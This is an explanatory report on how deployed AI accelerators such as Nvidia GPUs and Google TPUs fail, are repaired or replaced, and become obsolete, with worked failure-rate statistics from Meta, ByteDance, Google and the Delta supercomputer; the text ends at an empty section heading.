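# Failure rates, service life and obsolescence of deployed AI accelerators

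## What does it mean for an AI accelerator to fail, wear out or become obsolete?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, mainly multiplying large grids of numbers. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs for its own data centres. Companies install them by the tens of thousands, first to train models and then to run them for users.

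An accelerator can break, or it can wear out, meaning that it ages until breakdowns become frequent. It can also become obsolete, losing its value without any damage, when newer chips do the same work so much more cheaply that its owner switches it off. The owner's accountants spread the purchase price over a fixed number of years, which need not match any of these events. Arguments about how long accelerators last often confuse breakage, wear, obsolescence and the accounting period, partly because "failure" can mean anything from a program that crashed and restarted to a chip being returned to the manufacturer.

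### What is installed, and what a technician can swap

The processor shares its package with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another. The processor and the stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with thousands of very fine connections (Patooghy, 2025, *On the Thermal Vulnerability of 3D-Stacked High-Bandwidth Memory Architectures*). This arrangement makes the memory fast, but a technician normally cannot replace a faulty stack in the data centre.

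High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is more delicate than ordinary server memory. Its dense stacking, tiny vertical connections and high temperatures all add ways for it to fail. *RangeGuard* (2026) reports roughly 500 times as many errors per device in one HBM generation as in DDR4, a type of ordinary server memory. The comparison is rough because faster memory runs into the same permanent fault more often, which raises its error count.

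A typical server, or node, has several GPUs on a shared baseboard. Dell publishes the steps for replacing a single H100, Nvidia's main data-centre GPU of 2022. The technician powers off the server, removes the fan cage and undoes ten screws to free the GPU tray, which takes two people to carry. Four more screws release the GPU and its heatsink as one part. The other GPUs stay on the board but are idle during the replacement.

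Customers can replace the cheaper parts themselves. Lenovo's *Parts list* for a server with eight H100 or H200 GPUs classes fans, power supplies, ordinary memory modules and drives as customer-replaceable, but reserves the GPU and its baseboard for trained technicians. The list has 63 numbered entries, including screws and the label sheet, but none for HBM. Removing the whole baseboard takes two people and a lifting device rated for 181 kg, according to Lenovo's *Remove the H100/H200 GPU baseboard*. Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 Service Manual* (2025) also lists fans, power supplies, memory modules and drives as customer-replaceable, along with network cards, but not GPUs.

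Newer systems are designed as whole racks. Nvidia's *Hardware* guide to the DGX GB200 describes a rack of 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays, connected by nine switch trays and a backplane of copper cables. Power shelves feed a shared metal bar, liquid cools the processors, and the rack draws about 120 kilowatts, or 1.7 kilowatts per GPU. In this design, a small fault can idle healthy chips. Nvidia's *DGX GB200 Service Manual* (2025) requires technicians to power down a compute tray to replace a failed cache drive, which takes four GPUs offline.

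The successor, Vera Rubin, contains 1.3 million components per rack. Nvidia has removed the cables and hoses from its trays, which cuts the time to assemble a compute tray from nearly two hours to five minutes and lets operators replace a switch tray while the rack keeps running. Google's seventh-generation TPU is also grouped into larger units. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* page lists 192 gibibytes of HBM per chip, four chips per host computer, and blocks of 64 chips that combine into a pod of up to 9,216 chips.

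### Corrected errors, interruptions, repairs and replacements

The mildest event is an error that the hardware corrects by itself. Accelerator memory stores check bits alongside the data, and if a single bit flips, the chip uses them to restore the correct value. The job continues, and the only trace is a log entry. Nvidia's *Overview* of its memory-error features lists this correction as standard on its recent generations (Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell, from oldest to newest).

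An interruption stops a running job. If too many bits flip at once, the chip can detect the error but not correct it. The A100 and H100 then try to contain the damage by ending only the program that was using the bad memory address and marking that address as unusable. *Story of Two GPUs*, a 2025 study of both chips in the supercomputer Delta, explains that if containment fails, the whole GPU can become unusable until someone resets it or reboots the node. Nvidia's *GPU Debug Guidelines* (2026) call for no action on one common error code, a restart of the affected program after a contained memory error, and a reset or reboot after an uncontained one.

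A reset can also complete a repair to the GPU's memory. Each memory bank has spare rows, and a GPU from the Ampere generation or later can replace a degrading row with a spare, up to 512 times. According to Nvidia's *Row Remapping* page, the replacement takes effect at the next reset and lasts for the rest of the GPU's life.

Some faults persist after a restart and need repair. The fault may lie outside the accelerator, in which case a technician might reseat a cable or replace a power supply. Even a damaged accelerator can sometimes stay in service. On Hopper GPUs, Nvidia can permanently disable a faulty memory channel by programming fuses in the chip, after which the GPU operates normally. Some Blackwell products have spare memory channels. According to Nvidia's *RAS Repair* page, once two rows in a memory bank have been remapped, the GPU responds to the next uncorrectable error in that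 bank by switching to a spare channel, if one is available.

Replacement means that a technician removes the accelerator and installs another. Nvidia's *RMA Policy* (an RMA is an authorised return) sets thresholds for memory faults. A GPU qualifies for return if an uncorrectable error occurs in a bank that already has eight remapped rows or in a row that the GPU has already remapped, or if the total number of remapped rows exceeds 512. Nvidia's diagnostic tool must also confirm the fault. A GPU that meets these criteria may still be able to compute. Delta's engineers use their own rule and replace GPUs that repeatedly report failed remappings. Two operators with identical chips could therefore report different replacement rates.

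A failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing which events it counts. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters. Many of those failures needed repair by the vendor, and repaired machines go back to work, so this is not a replacement rate. If it were, IBM would be replacing between a quarter and more than half of the hardware every year. Similarly, Meta's often-quoted figure of 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days of training Llama 3 counts interruptions, not dead chips.

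### How to count failures

Two simple ratios do most of the work:

- annual failure rate = failures of a stated kind ÷ accelerator-years of operation
- mean time between failures = total operating time ÷ number of failures

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 chips for two years and replaces 20 of them with new ones. The fleet has run for 2,000 accelerator-years, so the annual failure rate, counting only replacements as failures, is 20 ÷ 2,000, or 1%. The mean time between replacements is 2,000 ÷ 20 = 100 years, or 876,000 hours. If the same fleet also logged 400 interruptions, its annual interruption rate would be 20% and its mean time between interruptions would be five years.

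These figures are also less precise than they look. According to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, precision depends on the number of failures and hardly at all on the number of units observed. With 20 replacements, the data are consistent with any true rate from about 0.6% to 1.5% a year.

Both ratios average over chips of every age. The hazard rate keeps age in view: it is the chance per unit of time that a unit which has survived so far now fails. IEEE's *Hazard Function* page gives the formula:

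h(t) = f(t) ÷ [1 − F(t)]

Here F(t) is the share of units that have failed by age t, and f(t) is the rate at which that share grows. Dividing f(t) by 1 − F(t), the share still working, gives the failure rate among surviving units. Adding up this hazard from age zero to t gives the cumulative hazard H(t), and the share that survives to age t is exp(−H(t)). If the hazard is a constant λ, the surviving share is exp(−λt), the exponential curve that Texas Instruments' *Reliability terminology* recommends for the normal working life of a chip. At a constant hazard of 1% a year, 94% of chips would still be working after six years.

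According to NIST, a hazard rate strictly describes only the first failure of units that leave the population when they fail, a restriction that writers on accelerators often ignore. A hazard rate therefore suits chips that are replaced when they fail. For a node that repeatedly stops and restarts, the appropriate measure is the rate at which failures recur in a system under repair.

A chip's mean time between failures is the inverse of the failure rate observed over some period, so it does not measure how long the chip will last. An operator could obtain a figure of 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years, from one month of data. If 10,000 new chips run for 730 hours each and 146 fail, the total of 7.3 million hours divided by 146 failures is 50,000 hours, although no chip is more than a month old. Similarly, if about one in a thousand thirty-year-olds dies each year, the "mean time between deaths" at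 that age is 1,000 years.

Even if the failure rate stayed constant, a mean time between failures of 50,000 hours would be a poor predictor of how long a single chip lasts. About 16% of chips would fail in the first year and half within four years, while 37% would last longer than 50,000 hours. And if the failures counted are interruptions, a chip may have a dozen of them without being replaced.

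A training job that spans every chip in a large cluster can stop when any one part fails. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each network link has a mean time to failure of five years, the first link failure in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would probably come within half an hour. Five years is 43,800 hours, which divided by 100,000 links is about 26 minutes.

When a fleet contains some bad nodes, its average failure rate is also too high for the typical node and far too low for the bad ones. *AIReSim* (2026) separates random failures from systematic ones, which have a lasting cause such as a manufacturing variation or a faulty configuration. Meta's engineers call a node with such a cause a "lemon". When they began detecting lemons and taking them out of use, the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs fell from 14% to 4%, according to *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning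 Research Clusters* (2024).

### The bathtub curve

The hazard rate of most products, plotted against age, is shaped like the cross-section of a bathtub. It starts high and falls quickly as units with manufacturing or assembly defects fail, a period that NIST says lasts from several weeks to a few months. The rate then stays flat for a long time, and IEEE's *Failure Rate* page attributes failures in this period to outside stresses and unforeseen events. Finally, the rate rises again as fatigue, corrosion and the slow degradation of materials cause a growing share of the surviving units to fail.

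Engineers often describe each part of the curve with the Weibull distribution, in which the share of units that have failed by age t is

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/α)^γ)

The scale α stretches the curve in time. The shape γ determines whether the hazard falls with age (γ below 1), stays level (γ equal to 1) or rises (γ above 1). In NIST's worked example, a car's fuel pump has a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 8,000 hours. At 800 hours of use a year, about 30% of such pumps fail within five years, and the hazard rises throughout.

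Failure rates measured during the flat stretch don't show when it will end. A fleet with a steady 1% replacement rate in its first three years could begin to wear out in year five or in year fifteen, and the early records would look the same. Statisticians call such records censored because observation stops while most units are still working, so their ages at failure are unknown. Any fleet of recent chips has this problem, and it is worse when the chips are reliable because there are fewer failures to learn from.

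### Four lifetimes of one chip

Physical life is how long an accelerator works, with ordinary repair. Economic life is how long its output is worth more than the cost of running it, including the value of the best other use of its power and space. Accounting life is the number of years over which the owner spreads its purchase cost. Companies call this "useful life" in their filings, though it is an accounting estimate. Service life is how long operators actually keep the accelerator in use.

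If the owner of a hypothetical $30,000 chip chooses an accounting life of six years and straight-line depreciation, which charges an equal share of the cost each year, the annual charge is $5,000.

At the end of year five, the chip still earns $1.00 an hour and costs $0.40 an hour to run, leaving $0.60. But the building has no spare power, and a newer chip using the same power and space would leave $0.90 an hour after all its costs, including purchase. The old chip's economic life in that building is therefore over, even though it still works, earns more than it costs to run and has a book value of $5,000. If the building had spare power, the $0.60 an hour would be a good reason to keep the old chip running.

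The owner does keep it on, but the reason is a contract that promises one customer that exact model until the end of year seven. The book value reaches zero at the end of year six, and the chip keeps working. The contract ends a year later and the owner scraps the machine, although the chip would have worked until year eleven if left running.

The chip's economic life was therefore five years, its accounting life six, its service life seven and its physical life eleven. The dispute over whether operators should write off such equipment over three years or six is mainly about economic and accounting life, and a low replacement rate cannot settle it. The owner's records will never show the eleven-year physical life, because the chip was still working when it left the building.

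## How often do hardware faults interrupt large training runs?

A training run on tens of thousands of GPUs typically stops every few hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the most detailed public record of one such run. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3, a language model with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. Over 54 days, the job stopped 466 times. Of these stops, 47 were planned, for example to upgrade firmware or change the training data. The other 419 were unexpected, or about one every 3.1 hours.

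| Cause | Unexpected interruptions | Share of 419 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 17.2% |
| Other GPU problems | 48 | 11.5% |
| Software bugs and dependencies | 56 | 13.4% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned maintenance of a host computer | 32 | 7.6% |
| Other server parts | 21 | 5.0% |
| Communication timeouts, cause unknown | 7 | 1.7% |

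These shares come from Meta's counts because one of Meta's printed percentages is wrong. Meta attributes 30.1% of interruptions to faulty GPUs, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The counts add up to 419, while the printed percentages add up to only 94.9%, so the error must be in the percentage. The same error lowers Meta's total for GPU problems from 64% to 58.7%.

Meta attributes about 78% of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The suspected problems include silent data corruption, in which a chip returns wrong results without reporting an error.

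The job still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. Even if the 466 stops caused all of the lost time, each accounted for less than 17 minutes of it on average.

Other writers sometimes misquote these figures. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta as reporting a hardware failure every 2.78 hours. That figure is 54 days divided by all 466 stops, so it counts software bugs and planned upgrades as hardware failures.

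### Where "9% a year" comes from

If all 16,384 GPUs ran for the full 54 days, they accumulated 21.2 million GPU-hours. The 419 unexpected interruptions then average one per 50,700 GPU-hours, or one per GPU every 5.8 years.

The much-repeated claim that 9% of AI GPUs fail each year follows from the first two rows of the table:

- GPU and memory events: 148 + 72 = 220
- GPU-years of operation: 16,384 × 54 ÷ 365 = 2,424
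- annual rate: 220 ÷ 2,424 = 9.1%

The calculation is correct, but it gives the rate at which GPU and memory faults interrupted the job. Meta's table doesn't show how many GPUs the company then replaced, and one faulty GPU could have caused several of the 220 interruptions.

The annual failure rate also depends on which rows of the table it includes. Counting every GPU problem would give 11%, and counting only the "faulty GPU" row would give 6%.

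Meta's interruption rate later fell. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with 3.8 for Llama 3. If each server held eight GPUs, as assumed in the other calculations here, the method that gave 9% for Llama 3 gives about 3% for this job.

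Nearly all of that fall came from interruptions that Meta attributed to faulty GPU computing, which dropped from about 6% to 0.8% a year per GPU. Those attributed to high-bandwidth memory fell only from 3.0% to 2.4%. Salpekar and colleagues credit work on specific failure modes and the "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Part of the improvement may instead reflect how interruptions were labelled. The newer job had 122 interruptions under "PCIe device", a category named after the connection between a server's processor and its other devices, and some of these involved GPUs reporting memory-type errors. Adding all 122 would raise the newer job's overall rate from 3% to 5%.

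A few machines can account for many interruptions. In the same job, Meta traced 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers to just seven servers.

### Why one fault stops thousands of chips

Most large training runs are synchronous. In each step, every group of GPUs processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The groups then combine their results. None of them can start the next step until the combined result is ready, so if one GPU fails, the rest have to wait.

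When a GPU fails, the others may wait for some time before the software detects the failure. In ByteDance's clusters, the default timeout for a lost GPU was about ten minutes, which Wan and colleagues cut to ten seconds by checking the hardware directly. A GPU that slows down is harder to find because it delays all the others without reporting an error.

A single hardware fault can also interrupt a model that is serving users. When Huawei split a large model across 80 of its accelerators, the failure of one could halt the whole deployment. Restarting took 83 seconds. *ReviveMoE* describes how rebuilding the connections without the failed chip cut the interruption to 10 seconds.

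If each chip causes interruptions independently at a constant rate λ, a job on n chips is interrupted at a rate of nλ, and the mean time between interruptions is 1 ÷ (nλ). Doubling the number of chips halves that time. At one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours, the expected gap is about two days on 1,024 GPUs, three hours on 16,384, half an hour on 100,000 and three minutes on a million.

Smaller runs provide a rough check on the Llama 3 rate. At that rate, a run on 480 GPUs would be interrupted every four or five days, and *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems "almost every week" on a run of that size. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that BLOOM, trained on 384 GPUs, had one or two GPU failures a week, compared with 1.3 interruptions expected at the Llama 3 rate. But it also reports that Meta's OPT-175B, trained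 on 992 A100s, had more than 40 interruptions in two weeks, when the same rate would give about seven. Interruption rates can clearly differ several-fold between clusters, so a rate measured on one cluster is a poor guide to the rate on another.

Chips also don't fail entirely independently. A power fault can shut down many servers at once, and a larger cluster may need extra layers of network equipment. Inverse scaling is a good first estimate for a given fleet, but it could be further off the more a cluster exceeds the sizes the operator has already run.

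### The 7.9-hour figure from Meta's research clusters

Meta's earlier study, *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, covers 11 months and more than 150 million GPU-hours on two clusters of A100s. It gives a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs and 1.8 hours for jobs on 16,384. These figures don't fit inverse scaling, under which 16 times as many GPUs would reduce 7.9 hours to about 30 minutes.

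Meta observed that jobs on 1,024 GPUs failed every 7.9 hours on average, but its figure of 1.8 hours for jobs on 16,384 GPUs is a projection, so the comparison doesn't show that large jobs are surprisingly robust. The projection matches the larger cluster's failure rate of 6.50 per 1,000 node-days. At that rate, a job on 16,384 GPUs, which uses 2,048 eight-GPU nodes, would fail 13.3 times a day, or once every 1.8 hours. A job on 1,024 GPUs would fail once every 28.8 hours, an interval 3.6 times as long as the one Meta observed.

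The study doesn't explain this gap. The 1,024-GPU jobs may have happened to run on worse nodes or during worse months, or failures may have been counted differently for the two figures. Either way, 7.9 hours shouldn't be treated as a general rate for clusters of that size, although *ReviveMoE* quotes it as one. That figure implies a failure every 8,100 GPU-hours, compared with 29,500 for the projection and 50,700 for Llama 3.

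### How checkpoints limit the loss

Operators regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters and the other data needed to resume training. After a failure, they swap in a spare node, load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since it was saved. *LLM360 K2* describes a training run with four spare nodes for the 60 in use.

Frequent checkpoints mean less repeated work but more time spent saving. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* expresses the share of time lost as

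L(t) = c/t + gλt/2

where t is the time between checkpoints, c is the time training pauses to save one, g is the number of GPUs and λ is the failure rate of each. The first term is the cost of saving. The second is the cost of repeated work: failures happen at a rate of gλ, and each wipes out half an interval on average. The loss is smallest when

t = √(2c/(gλ))

Epoch AI estimates that saving a checkpoint takes about 2.5 seconds for Llama 3. The best interval between checkpoints is then about four minutes, and saving checkpoints and redoing lost work together take up 2.1% of training time.

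Epoch AI argues from this that hardware failures won't cap the size of training runs. With the same model and 2.5-second pause, failures wouldn't arrive as fast as the system could save checkpoints until a cluster reached around 70 million GPUs. If GPUs saved copies in one another's memory instead of in central storage, the limit would rise to about 560 million. Larger clusters would normally train larger models, and allowing for that raises the limit to billions of GPUs or more. Spare machines wouldn't be a large expense either. For a million GPUs, Epoch AI estimates that 480 idle nodes, about 0.4% of all nodes, would be enough if each failed node took a day to replace.

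ByteDance already saves checkpoints in the memory of other machines. Its system makes one after every training step, with less than 0.9% overhead, and places each backup outside the group of machines that the system might remove together after a fault. A run would need very poor checkpointing to lose "days or even weeks of progress" to one failure, as Google Cloud's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* warns can happen.

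### Restarting takes longer than reloading

Epoch AI's formula leaves out the time needed to restart the job. If each restart takes time R, the extra fraction of training time lost is roughly gλR, where g is the number of GPUs and λ is the failure rate per GPU. With 100,000 GPUs, one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours and a ten-minute restart, restarts would take up about a third of training time, however good the checkpoints are. With 300,000 GPUs, failures would come every ten minutes on average, which is as long as a restart takes, so the job would hardly progress.

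Meta reports that recovery takes ten minutes on about 100,000 GPUs, after much work to shorten it. Finding replacement GPUs can take up to five minutes unless the operator keeps spares ready. The GPUs must then reconnect to one another, which takes 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds on 98,000. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal one. Loading the checkpoint is often a small part of the delay. In one restart described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it took 11.8% of the time between the failure and the next completed step.

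Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes. If each recovery took ten minutes, 44% of the time would be left for training. They divide the cluster into replicas of several thousand GPUs, each of which holds a full copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data. After a fault, only the affected replica restarts, while the others keep training. It copies their current state when it rejoins. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall from ten minutes to three, which Meta calculates raises useful training time to 80%. The method changes how much data the model sees in some steps, but experiments on 256 GPUs showed no significant harm to the model's quality.

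The case for the new method is strong, but the 44% may be too pessimistic. The A100 research cluster's rate of 6.50 failures per 1,000 node-days would give a failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. The newer rate from the 32,000-GPU job, 2.3 per 1,000 node-days, would give one every 50 minutes, and even the old method would then leave 80% of the time for training. Meta's largest cluster might be less reliable per GPU than its 32,000-GPU job because it spans several buildings, but the A100 cluster's rate is nearly three times the newer one.

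Epoch AI is right that checkpointing doesn't set a practical limit. The time it takes to restart every GPU after a fault does limit a synchronous run, but operators can reduce it by not stopping all the GPUs.

### Rates at other operators

Most of the failures in ByteDance's published totals have no confirmed hardware cause. Wan and colleagues report 38,236 "explicit" failures in three months on a platform that ran 778,135 training jobs. The failures include full disks and overloaded processors, and only 264 are listed as GPU memory errors or unavailable GPUs. The most common symptom, a "CUDA error", can come from faulty code or a faulty chip. When ByteDance investigated 62 illegal memory accesses in its larger jobs, it attributed 41 to users' code and 21 to infrastructure.

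Its figures for individual jobs are more useful. A three-month run on 9,600 Nvidia Hopper GPUs had 175 incidents, including 20 deliberate restarts to change code or data and 12 in which engineers reversed a faulty code change. In the other 143, the system removed suspect machines and restarted the run, a rate of one removal every 15 hours, or roughly one per 145,000 GPU-hours. The run spent up to 97% of its time on useful training. A one-month run of a different type of model on the same cluster had 80 removals, about one per 86,000 GPU-hours. Some of the removed machines were probably healthy, because the system removes a whole group when it can't quickly identify the faulty machine.

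*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) reports that 0.057% of the links between Alibaba's servers and their nearest switches fail each month. At that rate, 100,000 links would produce a failure about every 13 hours, far less often than the estimate of once every half-hour that *MCCL* cites. Links can also drop out briefly and recover. Borrill reproduces an industry projection that puts such dropouts at more than 30 times the rate of permanent failures in optical parts.

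Data on Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation come from a much smaller cluster. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) reports 17 failure events in 55 days on 504 B200 GPUs. Five involved NVLink, the connection between GPUs in a server, two were memory errors, and in two others a GPU disappeared from its server. That is one event per 39,000 GPU-hours, but with so few events the true figure could be from about 24,000 to 67,000. That range includes the Llama 3 rate, so these data can't show whether Blackwell is more or less reliable than Hopper.

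Recovery was slower than at Meta. The median downtime was 1.9 hours when software retried the job automatically and 3.3 hours when staff restarted it by hand. Three of the 63 nodes accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a node out of a job, often because it was slow.

These B200s are in ordinary eight-GPU servers. According to Google Cloud's guide, a fault in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks can affect several connected trays at once. A fault rate measured on separate servers may therefore not apply to those racks.

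Operators can make a new cluster much more reliable in its first months. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose daily hardware failure rate fell from 2% to 0.1%, though it doesn't specify whether this rate is per GPU, per machine or per job. Its engineers fixed recurring faults and kept machines with a history of failure out of large jobs, because they found that these machines were more likely to fail again even after repair. On another new system, described in *SIGMA* (2025), the longest run without a failure on 1,440 to 2,048 accelerators rose from 24 hours in March to 80 hours in July. This is a clear improvement, though the longest run is a poor guide to the average.

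### Google's TPU v4

*Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) reports that in an average Google supercomputer of 4,096 TPU v4 chips, 0.08% of the machines, 0.005% of the cables between chips and 0.04% of the optical switches fail each day. Each machine has four chips, so the supercomputer has 1,024 machines and loses one about every 29 hours. One of its 48 optical switches fails about every 52 days, but such a failure can affect every part of the system.

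A daily failure rate of 0.08% equals 29 failures a year for every 100 machines. The fault may lie in the host computer rather than the accelerator, and Google returns repaired machines to service after testing them.

Google also reports that the system was available 99.98% of the time, despite a machine failure nearly every day. Optical switches made this possible. The supercomputer consists of 64 blocks of 64 chips, and the switches can connect any free blocks into one system. When a machine fails, Google disconnects its block and connects a healthy one. The previous generation had fixed wiring, so a large job needed adjacent chips that were all working, and availability fell steeply as jobs approached 1,024 chips. A job on the newer system still has to restart from a checkpoint when one of its machines fails, but it doesn't have to wait for the repair. Hardware outages affected about 1%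 of training jobs.

Converted to the same unit, the published rates differ by a factor of almost 20:

| Fleet | Event counted | Chip-hours per event |
|---|---|---|
| Meta research clusters, 1,024-GPU jobs (*Revisiting Reliability*) | Job failure | 8,100 |
| OPT-175B, 992 A100s (*Efficient Training*) | Any interruption | Under 8,400 |
| Meta's larger research cluster (*Revisiting Reliability*) | Failure, cluster-wide rate | 29,500 |
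| 504 B200s (Lablup) | Failure event, including slowdowns | 39,000 |
| Llama 3, 16,384 H100s (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | Unexpected interruption | 50,700 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | Interruption | 83,000 |
| ByteDance, 9,600 Hopper GPUs (Wan and colleagues) | Removal of suspect machines | 86,000–145,000 |
| Google TPU v4 (Zu and colleagues) | Machine failure | 120,000 |

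Much of this spread comes from what each operator counts. The Google and ByteDance rows leave out most software faults, while the OPT-175B row includes every kind of stop. But rates also differ across Meta's three large fleets, and its newest job stops least often per GPU. For a well-run cluster of recent GPUs, one interruption per 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours is a reasonable planning figure. A new cluster, or one whose operator leaves bad nodes in use, could be interrupted several times as often.

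## How many accelerators have to be replaced each year?

The few public counts of replaced accelerators suggest that operators replace less than 1% a year. The most detailed count comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Story of Two GPUs* covers its 448 A100s over 895 days and its 608 H100s over 146 days. In that time, staff replaced four A100s that would no longer boot and two H100s with memory faults that the chips couldn't repair.

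As annual rates, these are:

- A100: 448 × 895 ÷ 365 = 1,099 GPU-years, and 4 ÷ 1,099 = 0.36%
- H100: 608 × 146 ÷ 365 = 243 GPU-years, and 2 ÷ 243 = 0.82%

Most errors on Delta didn't end in a replacement. The A100s logged 14,821 critical errors, or more than 13 per GPU per year and about 3,700 for every GPU that staff replaced.

### What six replacements can support

Counts this small leave a wide margin of error. If replacements happen independently at a constant rate, and m is the number expected over the period, the chance of seeing exactly k of them follows the Poisson distribution:

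P(k) = mᵏ × exp(−m) ÷ k!

The A100s had four replacements in 1,099 GPU-years. The 95% interval for the expected number of replacements runs from 1.09, at which four or more would have a 2.5% chance, to 10.24, at which four or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. Dividing by the GPU-years gives a replacement rate of 0.10–0.93% a year. The same method gives 0.10–3.0% a year for the H100s.

The data therefore can't show that H100s need replacing more often than A100s. If both had the same underlying rate, two or more of the six replacements would be H100s about 30% of the time. Pooling the two groups gives a replacement rate of 0.45% a year, with an interval of 0.16–0.97%.

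Much higher rates don't match the number of GPUs replaced at Delta. At 9% a year, the rate at which GPU and memory faults interrupted Llama 3's training, staff would have replaced about 99 A100s and 22 H100s.

The intervals account only for chance, and Delta's chips run under mild conditions. The A100s were busy 51% of the time on average and the H100s 41%, and liquid cooling kept their mean temperatures at 40°C and 37°C. If chips failed only while working, the rates per year of continuous use would be about 0.7% and 2.0%. That correction is probably too large, because idle chips fail too. On the supercomputer Summit, 43% of separate uncorrectable memory errors occurred in GPUs that weren't in use, according to data in *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024).

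The H100 figure is also extrapolated to a full year from less than five months of data. Those H100s are part of Nvidia's GH200, which tightly couples the GPU to a general-purpose processor, so they may not behave exactly like H100s in ordinary servers.

A much older set of chips had a similar rate. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, the generation before the A100, that ran for a year. The cluster had 58 hardware incidents. Resets fixed 50 of them, and the other eight required new parts: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. The paper's "6.25% annual device failure rate" divides all eight parts by the 128 GPUs. Counting only the GPU gives 0.78%.

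| Fleet | GPU-years | GPUs replaced | Annual rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, A100 | 1,099 | 4 | 0.36% | 0.10–0.93% |
| Delta, H100 | 243 | 2 | 0.82% | 0.10–3.0% |
| Second-hand V100s | 128 | 1 | 0.78% | 0.02–4.4% |

### How a GPU survives a memory fault

Delta's GPUs had far more memory faults than replacements because A100s and H100s can usually contain an uncorrectable error by ending the affected program, then remap the faulty memory row to a spare at the next reset. Two flipped bits in the same piece of data trigger remapping, as do repeated single-bit errors at the same address. If no suitable spare row is left, remapping fails, but containment may still keep the GPU usable.

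The V100 had no spare rows. According to Nvidia, older GPUs could only retire bad pages, up to 64 of them, and each retirement left a gap in the memory available to programs.

Delta's H100s had 24 uncorrectable memory errors, of which remapping succeeded for 16 and failed for eight. The Illinois team calculates that remapping or containment kept the GPU usable in 92% of cases. This figure may be too high, because it covers only events that followed a logged memory error within seconds. In total, the H100 logs contain 19 failed containments and 14 successful ones.

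All ten jobs that encountered a contained error on Delta still failed. The time a node is out of service varies widely. In November 2024, an uncorrectable error on one H100 node ended a job within 11 seconds, and the node ran no new jobs for about 19 hours. Five days later, a contained error ended another job on the same node, which returned to service after a two-minute reboot.

The H100s had these errors 3.2 times as often as the A100s. Their mean time between uncorrectable memory errors was 88,768 hours per GPU, or about ten years, compared with 283,271 hours, or 32 years, for the A100s. Most of the difference comes from the amount of memory, since each of these H100s has 96 GB and each A100 has 40 GB. Per gigabyte, the H100's time between errors was only about a quarter shorter, and with just 24 errors in one group and 34 in the other, that gap could easily be chance. The researchers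 suggest that a lower signalling voltage and a larger number of memory stacks, which makes heat harder to remove, also contribute, but they didn't test either idea.

The paper attributes the eight remapping failures to a shortage of spare rows, and points out that Nvidia kept the limit at 512 remappings per GPU when it increased the memory. The shortage was probably limited to particular parts of a GPU's memory. The 608 H100s logged only 16 successful remappings in total, so no GPU could have come near 512 during the study. Under Nvidia's rules, remapping also fails when one memory bank has already had eight rows replaced, or when a replaced row goes bad again. A few weak spots in memory could explain all eight failures, in which case a higher limit per GPU wouldn't have helped.

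### Downtime and spare GPUs

*Story of Two GPUs* puts the availability of each node at 99.4% for A100s and 99.3% for H100s, or nine to ten minutes of downtime a day. Availability here is the mean time between errors divided by the sum of that time and the mean time to recover. A100 nodes averaged 154 hours between critical errors and took 0.88 hours to recover, while H100 nodes averaged 292 hours and took 2.2 hours.

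These estimates are too pessimistic because they assume every critical error takes a node out of service. Of the H100s' 1,821 critical errors, 1,737 were memory-management errors, which a bug in a user's program can also cause. The team reports that 5,700 node-hours were lost to GPU problems. That is about 0.2% of Delta's roughly 2.8 million node-hours in the study period, so availability was about 99.8%.

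The team also simulated a month-long job that needed all 608 H100s. With a recovery time of 2.2 hours, the job needed 31 extra GPUs, or 5%, to run 99.9% of the time. Cutting recovery time to five minutes reduced the extra GPUs needed to 2%.

This 5% is a standing reserve for nodes waiting for a reset or repair, and operators don't use it up each year. At the H100 replacement rate, 608 GPUs would need about five replacements a year. At 99.3% availability, only about one of the 152 nodes would be down at any moment on average, but several could be down at once by chance. The share of nodes that are down varies less in larger clusters, so they should need a smaller percentage in reserve. This helps explain why Epoch AI's estimate for a million GPUs is much lower, at about 0.4% of nodes.

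### Memory errors on larger supercomputers

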